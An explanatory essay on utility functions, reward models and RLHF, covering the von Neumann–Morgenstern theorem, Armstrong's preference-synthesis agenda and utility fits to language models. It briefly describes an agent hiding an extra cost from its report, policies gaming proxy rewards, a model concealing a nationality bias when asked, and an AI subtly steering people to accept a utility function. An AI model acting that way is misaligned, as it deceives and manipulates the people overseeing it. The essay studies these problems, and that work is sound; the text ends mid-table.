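# Defining a utility function for human preferences, and whether human judgments can supply numerical rewards

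## Utilities, rewards and where the numbers come from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, and changes so as to receive higher numbers in future. For some tasks the number is easy to supply. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that in chess one can award 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other, and that, draws aside, these values cover everything the player cares about. But there is no formula for most of what people want from AI systems, such as helpful answers or considerate driving, so the number has to come from human judgment. Machine learning inherited from economics and decision theory the question of whether people can supply it, and in what form.

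An *outcome* is a complete way things could turn out. If someone asks an AI agent to arrange a holiday, the outcome is everything that follows, including the trip, the bill and any missed connection. An email the agent drafts to a hotel is only a piece of behaviour that leads to the outcome. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers and preferred gambles have higher expected numbers. A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives for a piece of behaviour, and training pushes the system to increase it. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation, usually by giving each possible action some probability. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the reward implied by people's judgments. Developers use one because people don't have time to judge every attempt the system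 makes in training.

These parts fit together in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three steps. Developers collect people's judgments of a sample of the system's behaviour. They fit a reward model r̂ to match those judgments as closely as possible. Then they adjust the policy to maximise the expected value of r̂(x) over the behaviour x that the policy produces, typically with a penalty for drifting far from the original system. The scheme assumes that the person giving feedback has desires consistent with some reward function, which Casper and colleagues treat as a simplification. The classical argument for such an assumption concerns preferences between gambles.

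### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers of this kind can represent a person's preferences. They started from preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any option with known probabilities for its possible outcomes, and a certain outcome is the special case with probability 1. If a lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

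EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, some probability mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
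- Independence: mixing A and B each with the same chance of the same third option leaves the preference between them as it was.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Textbook lists of the axioms vary a little. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds a fifth, under which two lotteries that give each outcome the same overall probability are equally good, however many stages they have.

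Transitivity is the easiest of these to accept, and the last two need examples. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of an identical coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the coin's bias. Continuity implies that someone who wants $10 would accept a small enough risk of death to get it. Many people insist they would accept no such risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), continuity is the reason one number per outcome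 is enough. Without it, preferences may need a list of numbers in order of priority.

The axioms are conditions that real people sometimes break. The theorem also shows less about the mind than it may seem to because, as Stefánsson stresses, the utility numbers describe a person's preferences and need not correspond to anything the person would recognise on introspection.

### Measuring a utility with lotteries

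The theorem also yields a method of measurement, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proposed in 1926. Take three holidays, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for the purpose: Cardiff, which the person likes best, Amsterdam, which the person likes least, and Bangkok in between. Give Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. Now offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with probability p of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. At p = 0.95 the person may well take the lottery, and at p = 0.2 Bangkok. By continuity there is a tipping point somewhere. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.7, then

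u(Bangkok) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

One tipping point for each intermediate outcome determines the whole utility function, and independence lets us apply the answers to gambles that nobody asked about. For example, a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has utility 0.35, because the person could exchange Bangkok for the equally good lottery and would then hold a 35% chance of Cardiff and a 65% chance of Amsterdam.

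The 1 and the 0 were conventions. If the scale had run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 3.8, and every preference would have been the same. In general, if u represents someone's preferences through its expected value, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero point and the size of a degree. A utility of 0 therefore does not mean "worthless", and it makes no sense to call an outcome with utility 0.8 twice as good as one with 0.4. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is 7/3 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale.

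Each person's utility scale is also separate. Two people might give identical answers to every lottery question even though one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare. A developer who pools many raters' judgments into one reward model makes such an assumption, knowingly or not.

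Suppose now that the same person gives only a ranking: Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff is fixed at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok could be any number between them, such as 0.01 or 0.99, since every such number keeps the order. Two people with this ranking can therefore choose differently when offered either Bangkok or an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. Someone whose utility for Bangkok is 0.7 takes Bangkok, while someone whose utility for it is 0.3 takes the gamble.

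Whether 0.7 measures how *much* the person likes Bangkok is disputed. Stefánsson describes two people who both say that each extra pound is worth as much to them as the last. One eagerly accepts an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. The lottery method would treat this difference in temperament as a difference in what money is worth to them. Many economists have accepted this, on the view that utility is only meant to represent and predict choices. The objection matters little for ranking gambles, provided the person's choices obey the axioms, but it matters more if the numbers are read as preference strength, meaning how much better one option is than another.

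### Order and size

An *ordinal* judgment gives only an order, such as "A is better than B". In a *cardinal* judgment the size also has meaning, as in "A is five times as large an improvement as B". Ordinal numbers can label a ranking, but their averages are meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example. Suppose one coin flip is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. If only the order of the numbers matters, the 5 could be replaced with 10. The second average would then be 5, and the second flip would look better even though the person's ranking of the options hasn't changed.

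The form of a question does not settle which kind of judgment comes back. A mark of 4 out of 5 looks cardinal, but it is so only if the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much to the rater as the step from 4 to 5. Conversely, plain preferences can carry information about size if the options include lotteries. Bowling and colleagues point out that A beats B by the same margin as C beats D exactly when the person is indifferent between a coin flip over A and D and a coin flip over B and C. (Write the margins as u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), move the negative terms across, and halve both sides.)

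Much of the data used to train language models falls between the two kinds. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, which ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, which discards what the raters recorded about how much better one response was.

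### Why a utility is not yet a reward

Classical utility theory deals with final outcomes, whereas a learning system usually needs numbers along the way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton connected the two with the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the system receives. Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when this is true. They begin with utilities over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. The reward for a step can then be defined as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, so that the rewards sum to the total change in utility. But such a reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, and computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

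For a reward that depends on the latest step alone, the preferences have to satisfy one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Placing the same event t in front of two histories must scale the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on the event and not on the histories. Given this and the four older axioms, the utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is

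u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for that one step. If γ is always 1, a person facing two equally likely histories does not mind which of them an extra event delays, even when one history is far better than the other. That is a substantive claim about how value accumulates over time, and someone could obey von Neumann and Morgenstern to the letter and still reject it.

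Some of this is hard to see because the terms overlap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a reward function as a function from outcomes to numbers. It calls the designer's real preferences the "true reward" and whatever the system optimises instead a "proxy reward", which may come from a model fitted to human choices. This true reward is a utility function. Lambert complains more broadly that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, though costs come from control engineering, where they are physical and measurable, while preferences are human and unstable.

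People judge behaviour partly by what they expect it to lead to, so a proxy reward learned from their judgments can treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that cannot tell which is true will not know whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream. The paper also models how serious this confusion can be. A system can reach a large reward M only by passing through an unpleasant way station, where the reward is −1 per step, and after each M it must wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the proxy assigns the way station a reward of M/20 because it leads to M. If the wait is long enough, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the way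 station forever, collecting M/20 per step according to the proxy but −1 per step according to the person's actual preferences. Van Roy recounts a similar result from a 2017 experiment, in which people compared clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the policy trained on people's choices stalled at the top of the ladder.

### When training needs a number

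A policy that acts with some randomness is itself a lottery over results, so training has to compare lotteries. Suppose Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, and one policy always books Bangkok while another books Cardiff 60% of the time and Amsterdam the rest. The second policy has an expected utility of 0.6, so it is worse than the first if Bangkok's utility is 0.7 and better if it is 0.5. The three cities rank in the same order either way, so their ranking alone can't determine which policy is better. The common algorithms also use the size of the reward at every update. The further an attempt's reward is above the average, the more they raise the probability of behaving that way again.

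Marklund and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive factor, does not change which policy has the highest average reward. RLHF complicates this slightly because it also penalizes a policy for drifting from the original system, and that penalty does not scale with the rewards. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes the penalty count for a tenth as much, which can change which policy is best.

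Choosing among finished candidates is much simpler. A knockout tournament of fifteen pairwise comparisons will find the best of sixteen drafts, provided the user's judgments are transitive. If the drafts are given numerical scores, changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same draft with the highest score.

### Four ways to get the number

One answer is to write the utility function down, as one can for chess. Defenders of this approach can cite the theorem that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms has a utility function. Van Roy doubts that people can write one down in complex domains, where there may be infinitely many situations and specifying them all would take too much work.

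A second answer is to ask people for scores, say from 1 to 5, and either use the scores as the reward or train a model to predict them. The scores give the algorithm a number directly, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that rating an action in isolation feels very hard.

The third is to ask which of two behaviours is better and fit a model that infers scores to explain the answers. The usual assumption, the *Bradley-Terry model*, is that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their hidden scores, so it is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one unit higher. Each answer only ranks the two behaviours, so the information about how far apart their scores are must come from how often people choose A over B and from the assumed curve.

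The last answer is to do without scores. One can train a policy directly on the comparisons, for instance by treating them as a game in which each player offers an option and tries to maximize how much people prefer it to the other player's. Others object to the premise that the first three answers share. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a utility or reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. They propose holding AI systems to standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate among themselves.

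## The case for writing human preferences as one utility function

An explicit utility function need not be written out by hand, which Van Roy doubts people can do. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for synthesising one person's preferences into a utility function. People would choose the rules of the synthesis, and an AI system would do most of the work of inferring the preferences. Armstrong estimated a little over a 10% chance that the plan would lead to safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods.

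### What an explicit function would offer

People can examine an explicit function before any system acts on it. Taylor and colleagues (2016) observe that naive attempts to write a formal objective usually turn out, on inspection, to reward unintended behaviour. This is a problem for hand-written objectives, but it also shows that inspection can reveal faults on paper. Armstrong wanted to test in toy environments whether the synthesis behaved as expected, and to check the finished function against a short list of criteria for disaster.

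An explicit function also settles trade-offs in advance. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes someone who swaps a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, and the cherry pie for a maple pie, but still prefers the mousse to the maple pie. This person will eventually notice the circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects that people who can modify their own minds will remove such inconsistencies, which lose value pointlessly, and will end up with something close to a utility function anyway. He says some investment bankers have already turned themselves into maximisers of expected money within a certain range. He would rather choose the function deliberately than let preferences drift into one.

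Armstrong also holds that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, which weakens this argument. A strict rule-follower has one, with utility 1 for keeping every rule and 0 for breaking any. Someone who wants the order of the offers to determine their choice can have a function that depends on the order. So having a utility function guarantees very little, and the benefit must come from what people put into it and from keeping it fixed.

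The third attraction of a utility function over all outcomes is that it ranks situations nobody has judged. Armstrong considers it a fairly tractable problem that human preferences are contradictory, changeable and easy to manipulate. He thinks the harder problem is that they are underdefined in situations people haven't judged. When an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, for example, people can treat it as tyranny to resist or as democratic politics to endure, and many have no settled preference until they pick a category. Any method has to extrapolate in such cases, but an explicit synthesis at least lets people see and argue about the rule it uses.

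Finally, a utility function scores outcomes, whether or not an overseer sees them. Suppose the holiday agent misses a connection, pays for a new ticket and leaves this out of its report. A rater who reads only the report will give the same score as if nothing had gone wrong. A utility function gives a lower score because the bill is higher. Hiding the bill therefore doesn't raise the agent's score, though the agent still has to work out what the outcome is and may get this wrong.

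### Finding the pieces

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models, the small pictures of the world in which they imagine one thing going better than another. He does not infer them from behaviour because he and Mindermann had argued, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot determine the preferences of someone whose degree of rationality is unknown. A *partial preference* is a preference within such a mental model. It compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else. For example, someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than alone is thinking about the film, themselves and the friend, and the rest of the universe could change without affecting that preference.

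Armstrong says that treating these judgments as the person's real preferences is an assumption. He makes it because he thinks people who lie about what they want usually know they are lying, since their words differ from what they are picturing.

At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind, so the agenda adds the ones that a short hypothetical question would produce. The question has to be short because a long conversation can create the preference it was meant to discover. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example of a question that is too complicated. During the fire at Notre-Dame, ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% risk that all of them die. Most people would have to reason their way to an answer, so the answer combines several partial preferences and is not a basic one.

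The system must also work out what the thoughts refer to, which Armstrong would test by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity labelled "hunger" predicts sex rather than eating, the label is wrong. He calls this first half of the project the more important one and expects it to draw on neuroscience.

Armstrong's method then gives each partial preference a weight for how strongly the person feels it and a label for its type. Some preferences are about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Others are about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only true things. *Meta-preferences* are about preferences themselves, such as wanting to be more generous, and a few of these concern how the synthesis should be done. Because it uses weights, the method needs cardinal judgments from the start, not just a ranking.

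### Putting them together

In the first version of the synthesis, the system groups similar partial preferences and generalises each group into a ranking of every possible world by the concern those preferences share. It then converts the resulting scales to common units, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong did the conversion with a rule that gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the average outcome 0.

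In one of his examples, a person wants to be thin and also wants a delicious piece of cake. This illustration uses three outcomes, with invented raw values for each desire. Normalising a column means subtracting its average and dividing by the distance from the average to the best value.

| Outcome | Pleasure, raw | Thinness, raw | Pleasure, normalised | Thinness, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
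| No cake | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Small slice | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Large slice | 5 | −5 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, the small slice is the best outcome, and it remains so unless one desire has more than four times the weight of the other. Armstrong hopes for this behaviour because he thinks human preferences are rarely exact opposites and that a weighted sum will usually find the compromise.

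Meta-preferences change the weights. If pleasure has weight 5 and thinness weight 1, the large slice scores 3.5 and the small slice 3. But many people want their long-term aims to count for more than their passing cravings. If that wish raises the weight of thinness to 2, the small slice scores 3.5 and the large slice 2. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it in an ordering, which prevents circular references.

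The example also reveals a weakness, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option is best. Suppose the person could also eat the whole cake, with a raw value of 3 for pleasure (it would be sickening) and −34 for thinness. The average for pleasure stays at 3, so the normalised values for pleasure do not change. The average for thinness falls from −2 to −10, and its normalised values become 1 for no cake, 0.9 for the small slice and 0.5 for the large one. The large slice now beats the small one by 1.5 to 1.4. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no way of normalising with all the formal properties one would want, though he thought several ways were acceptable.

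He later found a different fault, which he describes in *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with weight 1. Adding the normalised utilities puts A above C by 1. If the person then mentions that they also prefer A to C, the gap grows to 2, although the first two preferences already implied the third. Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a request for a gap of a certain size, and chooses the utilities that come closest to meeting all the requests. For these three preferences it minimises

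(1 − [U(A) − U(B)])² + (1 − [U(B) − U(C)])² + (1 − [U(A) − U(C)])².

The solution puts B midway between A and C, with steps of 2/3. The gap between A and C is therefore 4/3, a compromise between the 2 that the first two preferences together imply and the 1 that the third specifies. The same formula gives the three desserts equal scores if each preference in the circle has the same weight, because the gaps around a circle must sum to zero. By this point the defender of an explicit function is fitting scores to comparisons, much as a reward model does, except that each comparison comes with a strength.

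Armstrong treats identity preferences separately because he thinks they are more fragile. He combines them using a smoothed minimum. Suppose two identity preferences could be satisfied to degrees 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.4. A sum favours the first option, while a minimum favours the second, in which neither part of the person's identity is nearly lost.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the whole procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg anywhere else, so the method sets the averages of the two groups equal by default. This makes some positions on the belt count as good, which makes no sense, and a meta-preference that only the bins should matter is needed to correct it. When purple objects arrive, there are at least three reasonable ways to extend the function: ignore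 them, count them as partly red or partly blue, or add new bins. The choice depends on the learning algorithm, the designers' defaults or the robot's meta-preferences. So the function covers cases the robot hasn't judged, but the original preferences do not determine how. Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name *concept extrapolation*, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One example there is how to extend the concept of a hot dog to a new combination of sausage and bread.

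### Adequate, not uniquely correct

Armstrong aims for an *adequate* utility function, which respects most of what the person cares about and avoids disaster. The procedure involves too many arbitrary choices to produce the one true utility function, and he does not want it to. If small changes to the procedure led to terrible results, he would take that as a sign that the whole approach had failed.

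He illustrates this with someone who splits their moral allegiance equally between maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare. A powerful AI might create a very different future if the split were 45 to 55. Each future might look bad when judged by the exact weights that produced the other, but the person's allegiance was never that precise, so they should find both about equally good. This is plausible for someone with vague preferences, but it is less reassuring about larger errors, such as leaving out a preference altogether.

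Armstrong is also wary of refining preferences until they are fully consistent, because very simple preferences are the easiest to make consistent. He imagines a version of himself who keeps wishing to be more compassionate, comes to value insects and then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes humans to protect the mountains. Staying close to a person's starting preferences also has a drawback, since the synthesis corrects factual mistakes but will still give a cruel person a cruel utility function. The agenda does not cover combining different people's functions.

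### Objections to the agenda

Armstrong argued that even a rough approximation of the ideal function would avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain, but people can see that this would be a disaster, so he reasoned that a very intelligent AI would see it too. A commenter objected that the synthesis procedure is separate from the AI and only supplies it with the finished function, so the AI's intelligence cannot be used to catch mistakes in the synthesis. Armstrong replied that he was assuming the AI had been given the definition of the ideal synthesis, along with valid ways of approximating it. Asked how anyone could be confident that the definition captured what people care about, he pointed to the rest of the agenda and said more research was needed. The reply answers the objection only in part, because a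 more intelligent AI would also compute a bad definition more accurately.

Another commenter valued positive conscious experience but did not know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and doubted that standard machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible world. Armstrong thought the difficulty lay in the earlier step of working out what thoughts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do it. This is a large concession, because one of the main reasons for wanting a utility function was to cover unfamiliar situations.

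A longer reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, appeals to what Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that large models with a lot of computing power have tended to beat systems built from human insight. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing the features by hand, and Armstrong's agenda has many hand-designed parts. Armstrong answered in the interview that researchers in image recognition can check their results against the right labels. Nobody has the right utility function to check against, so researchers cannot learn from data, for example, how far to simplify a person's values. That is a good reason for some hand-made choices, but it does not address another worry in the same reply, that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

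Armstrong worried that people would reject any function presented as their true preferences just because a machine had presented it. The agenda suggests involving the person in constructing the function, and even having the AI subtly steer them towards accepting one that is known to be fairly safe. A commenter asked why the AI should not let people change their minds, since anyone who discovered the steering would trust the AI less. Armstrong's other main worry was moral growth. People want their values to keep improving, and he could not fully explain how improvement differs from drift.

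According to one comment on the robot model, people may be unable to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realize it. A synthesis that uses their stated weights uncorrected would carry the error into the final function.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Armstrong's agenda contains no experiment on a real person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to a wide range of outcomes, but they used the preferences of language models rather than people. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because an undecided model often picks the same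 letter every time.

To turn the choices into numbers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This *Thurstonian* model resembles Bradley-Terry, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one and a separate amount of noise for each outcome. A program chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

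As models became larger, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the utilities of lotteries came closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them or placed them after long passages of code.

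The study also gives the best practical support for the argument from inspection. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives and found that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. The bias became visible only when the researchers combined many choices into one function. They then trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger language model played citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

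Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They compared 100 of these series with 30 fixed alternatives and calculated the share of pairings in which the model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. With reasoning off, the share was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, it was 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in a series counts as a failure. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, which is hard to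 reconcile with the claim that coherence grows with scale.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the fit across seven models, with utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. These results undermine the idea that the fitted utilities are goals the models pursue. They matter less for Armstrong's intended use, where the function guides a different system and need not motivate the person it describes.

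Some researchers now use language models to write down a person's utility function by turning an ordinary-language description of what the person wants into explicit scores or values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could produce these numbers. A model can value two offers separately, or it can estimate the price change that would make the person indifferent between them. If the dollar scale is stable, the difference between the two values should equal that price change. The paper concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent, so the utility function assigned to a person may depend on which question the developer asks.

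## Why a utility function over outcomes is harder to produce than a judgment between two options

Someone who says they would rather have one holiday than another has compared only two outcomes. A utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, including ones nobody has imagined, and specify how much better one is than the other. This is harder for several reasons, and people who favour explicit functions have some reply to each.

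### Too many outcomes to list

Suppose only thirty yes-or-no features of a holiday matter, such as whether it is by the sea and whether the flight is direct. They combine into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, outcomes. Nobody can assign a number to each one, and a complete outcome has far more than thirty features that could matter.

Ranking even 1,000 outcomes can take thousands of comparisons. There are 1000! (1000 × 999 × … × 1) possible orders. In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one takes at least log₂(1000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. At ten seconds each, that is almost 24 hours of work, assuming no mistakes. The resulting ranking still doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

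Questions about lotteries show how far apart outcomes are in value, and they make the full ranking unnecessary. Finding the best and worst of 1,000 outcomes takes at most 1,498 comparisons. The person can then compare each of the other 998 with a gamble between those two. Seven answers, each halving the range of probabilities, find the probability at which the person's preference switches to within one percentage point. The total is 8,484 questions, slightly fewer than for the ranking alone. But these questions are much stranger. Most people can say whether they prefer a week in Cardiff to a week in Bangkok, but few could say whether they prefer Bangkok to a 63% chance of the best outcome on the list and a 37% chance of the worst. If the list runs from a violent death to a perfect life, two ordinary holidays may also be less than one point apart, and the method will not distinguish them.

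People also contradict themselves. When their answers form a cycle, no ranking fits all of them, and finding a ranking that violates the fewest answers is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. A designer can instead use Armstrong's least-squares method, which only requires solving linear equations. That method gives his three desserts equal scores, whereas a ranking with the fewest violations keeps two of the preferences and reverses the third. If the three preferences are equally strong, the answers give no reason to reverse one rather than another.

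The best reply to the counting argument is that a formula can calculate utility from an outcome's features, so nobody needs to list the outcomes. With one weight per feature, the holiday function needs thirty numbers instead of a billion, and a term for every pair of features adds 435 more. But the formula must have the right form, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which a weighted sum does not. Suppose a car trip is a success only if the car arrives *and* has no collision. After a collision, arriving is worth no more than failing to arrive, so the weight on arriving must be zero. By the same reasoning, the weight on avoiding collisions must be zero, which makes a perfect trip worth no more than a failed one. Adding a term for the pair solves this, but the designer has to know that it is needed.

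A reward model fitted to comparisons also has to generalise from a small sample to a huge space, but the people who make the comparisons do not have to choose the formula.

### Describing what matters

A formula over features is useful only if the designer can define the features and the system can detect them. Knox and colleagues tried to define three features for a self-driving car and had trouble with all of them. One was progress, which can be measured as the distance covered divided by the length of the route. This measure gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops people halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though the researchers would much prefer the second. How bad a drop-off point is also depends on the passenger's plans, because someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or only a snack.

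We could measure obedience to the law by the penalties for breaking it, but these come as fines, lost hours and prison time, with no obvious conversion between them. We could measure passenger experience with surveys, but these rely on biased self-reports, and it is unclear what the questions should cover. A driver who brakes late can frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger.

A passenger can still say which of two rides was better without defining comfort or specifying how much comfort is worth a given fine.

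Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit, based on what people would pay for each outcome. They found this easier than expected. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death, for example, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A common unit helps the designer combine features, but not define them. Rich people can also pay more for the same comfort, so a function based on willingness to pay would favour them unless the designer corrected for it.

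Christiano points out that a reward function that scores a record of the system's behaviour will miss whatever the record leaves out, just like the rater who reads only the holiday agent's report. The function could instead assign values to the outcomes themselves, or "possible worlds". Christiano thinks this might avoid the problem but seems to need a particular form of model-based reinforcement learning. The system would have to keep a model of the world, predict which world each action leads to, and apply the function to that prediction. The most effective training methods may not produce systems of this kind. Developers do not build language models around a list of possible worlds that a designer could score.

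Language models make many features easier to define. A designer can now write "the passenger was frightened" and have a model judge whether a description of the ride fits. But the utility function then depends on the model's judgment, which may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that in most cases a reward cannot be specified perfectly, and that researchers should plan for a lasting difference between what a function rewards and what people want. It compares this to writing a contract. The parties cannot provide for everything, so they often leave terms open and expect a court with better information to fill them in later. A defender of explicit functions can accept this and treat the function as a draft that people complete as new cases arise, but then the function no longer settles every trade-off in advance.

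### Errors under optimisation

Small errors in a utility function can matter even if they average zero, because a system that searches for the highest score tends to select options whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 options are equally good, and each score contains an independent error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will overstate its option's value by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. The figure is about 0.56 with two options and about 4.9 with a million.

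No harm results in this example because every option is equally good. Suppose instead that the true quality of the options also varies, again with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error. The chosen option has a true quality of about 2.3, which is below the 3.2 of the best option available but far above the average of 0 for a random one. Someone who knows the size of the errors can correct the exaggeration by halving every score, but this does not change which option scores highest.

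The same arithmetic applies to scores that a model infers from comparisons, since these also contain errors. A rater who picks between two finished drafts can also be wrong, but the choice involves only two errors instead of a thousand.

Leaving something out of the function altogether is a more serious problem than independent errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives an AI system a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as it can.

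Their example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. The values below are invented for illustration and use the whole budget of 100 at each stage.

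| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
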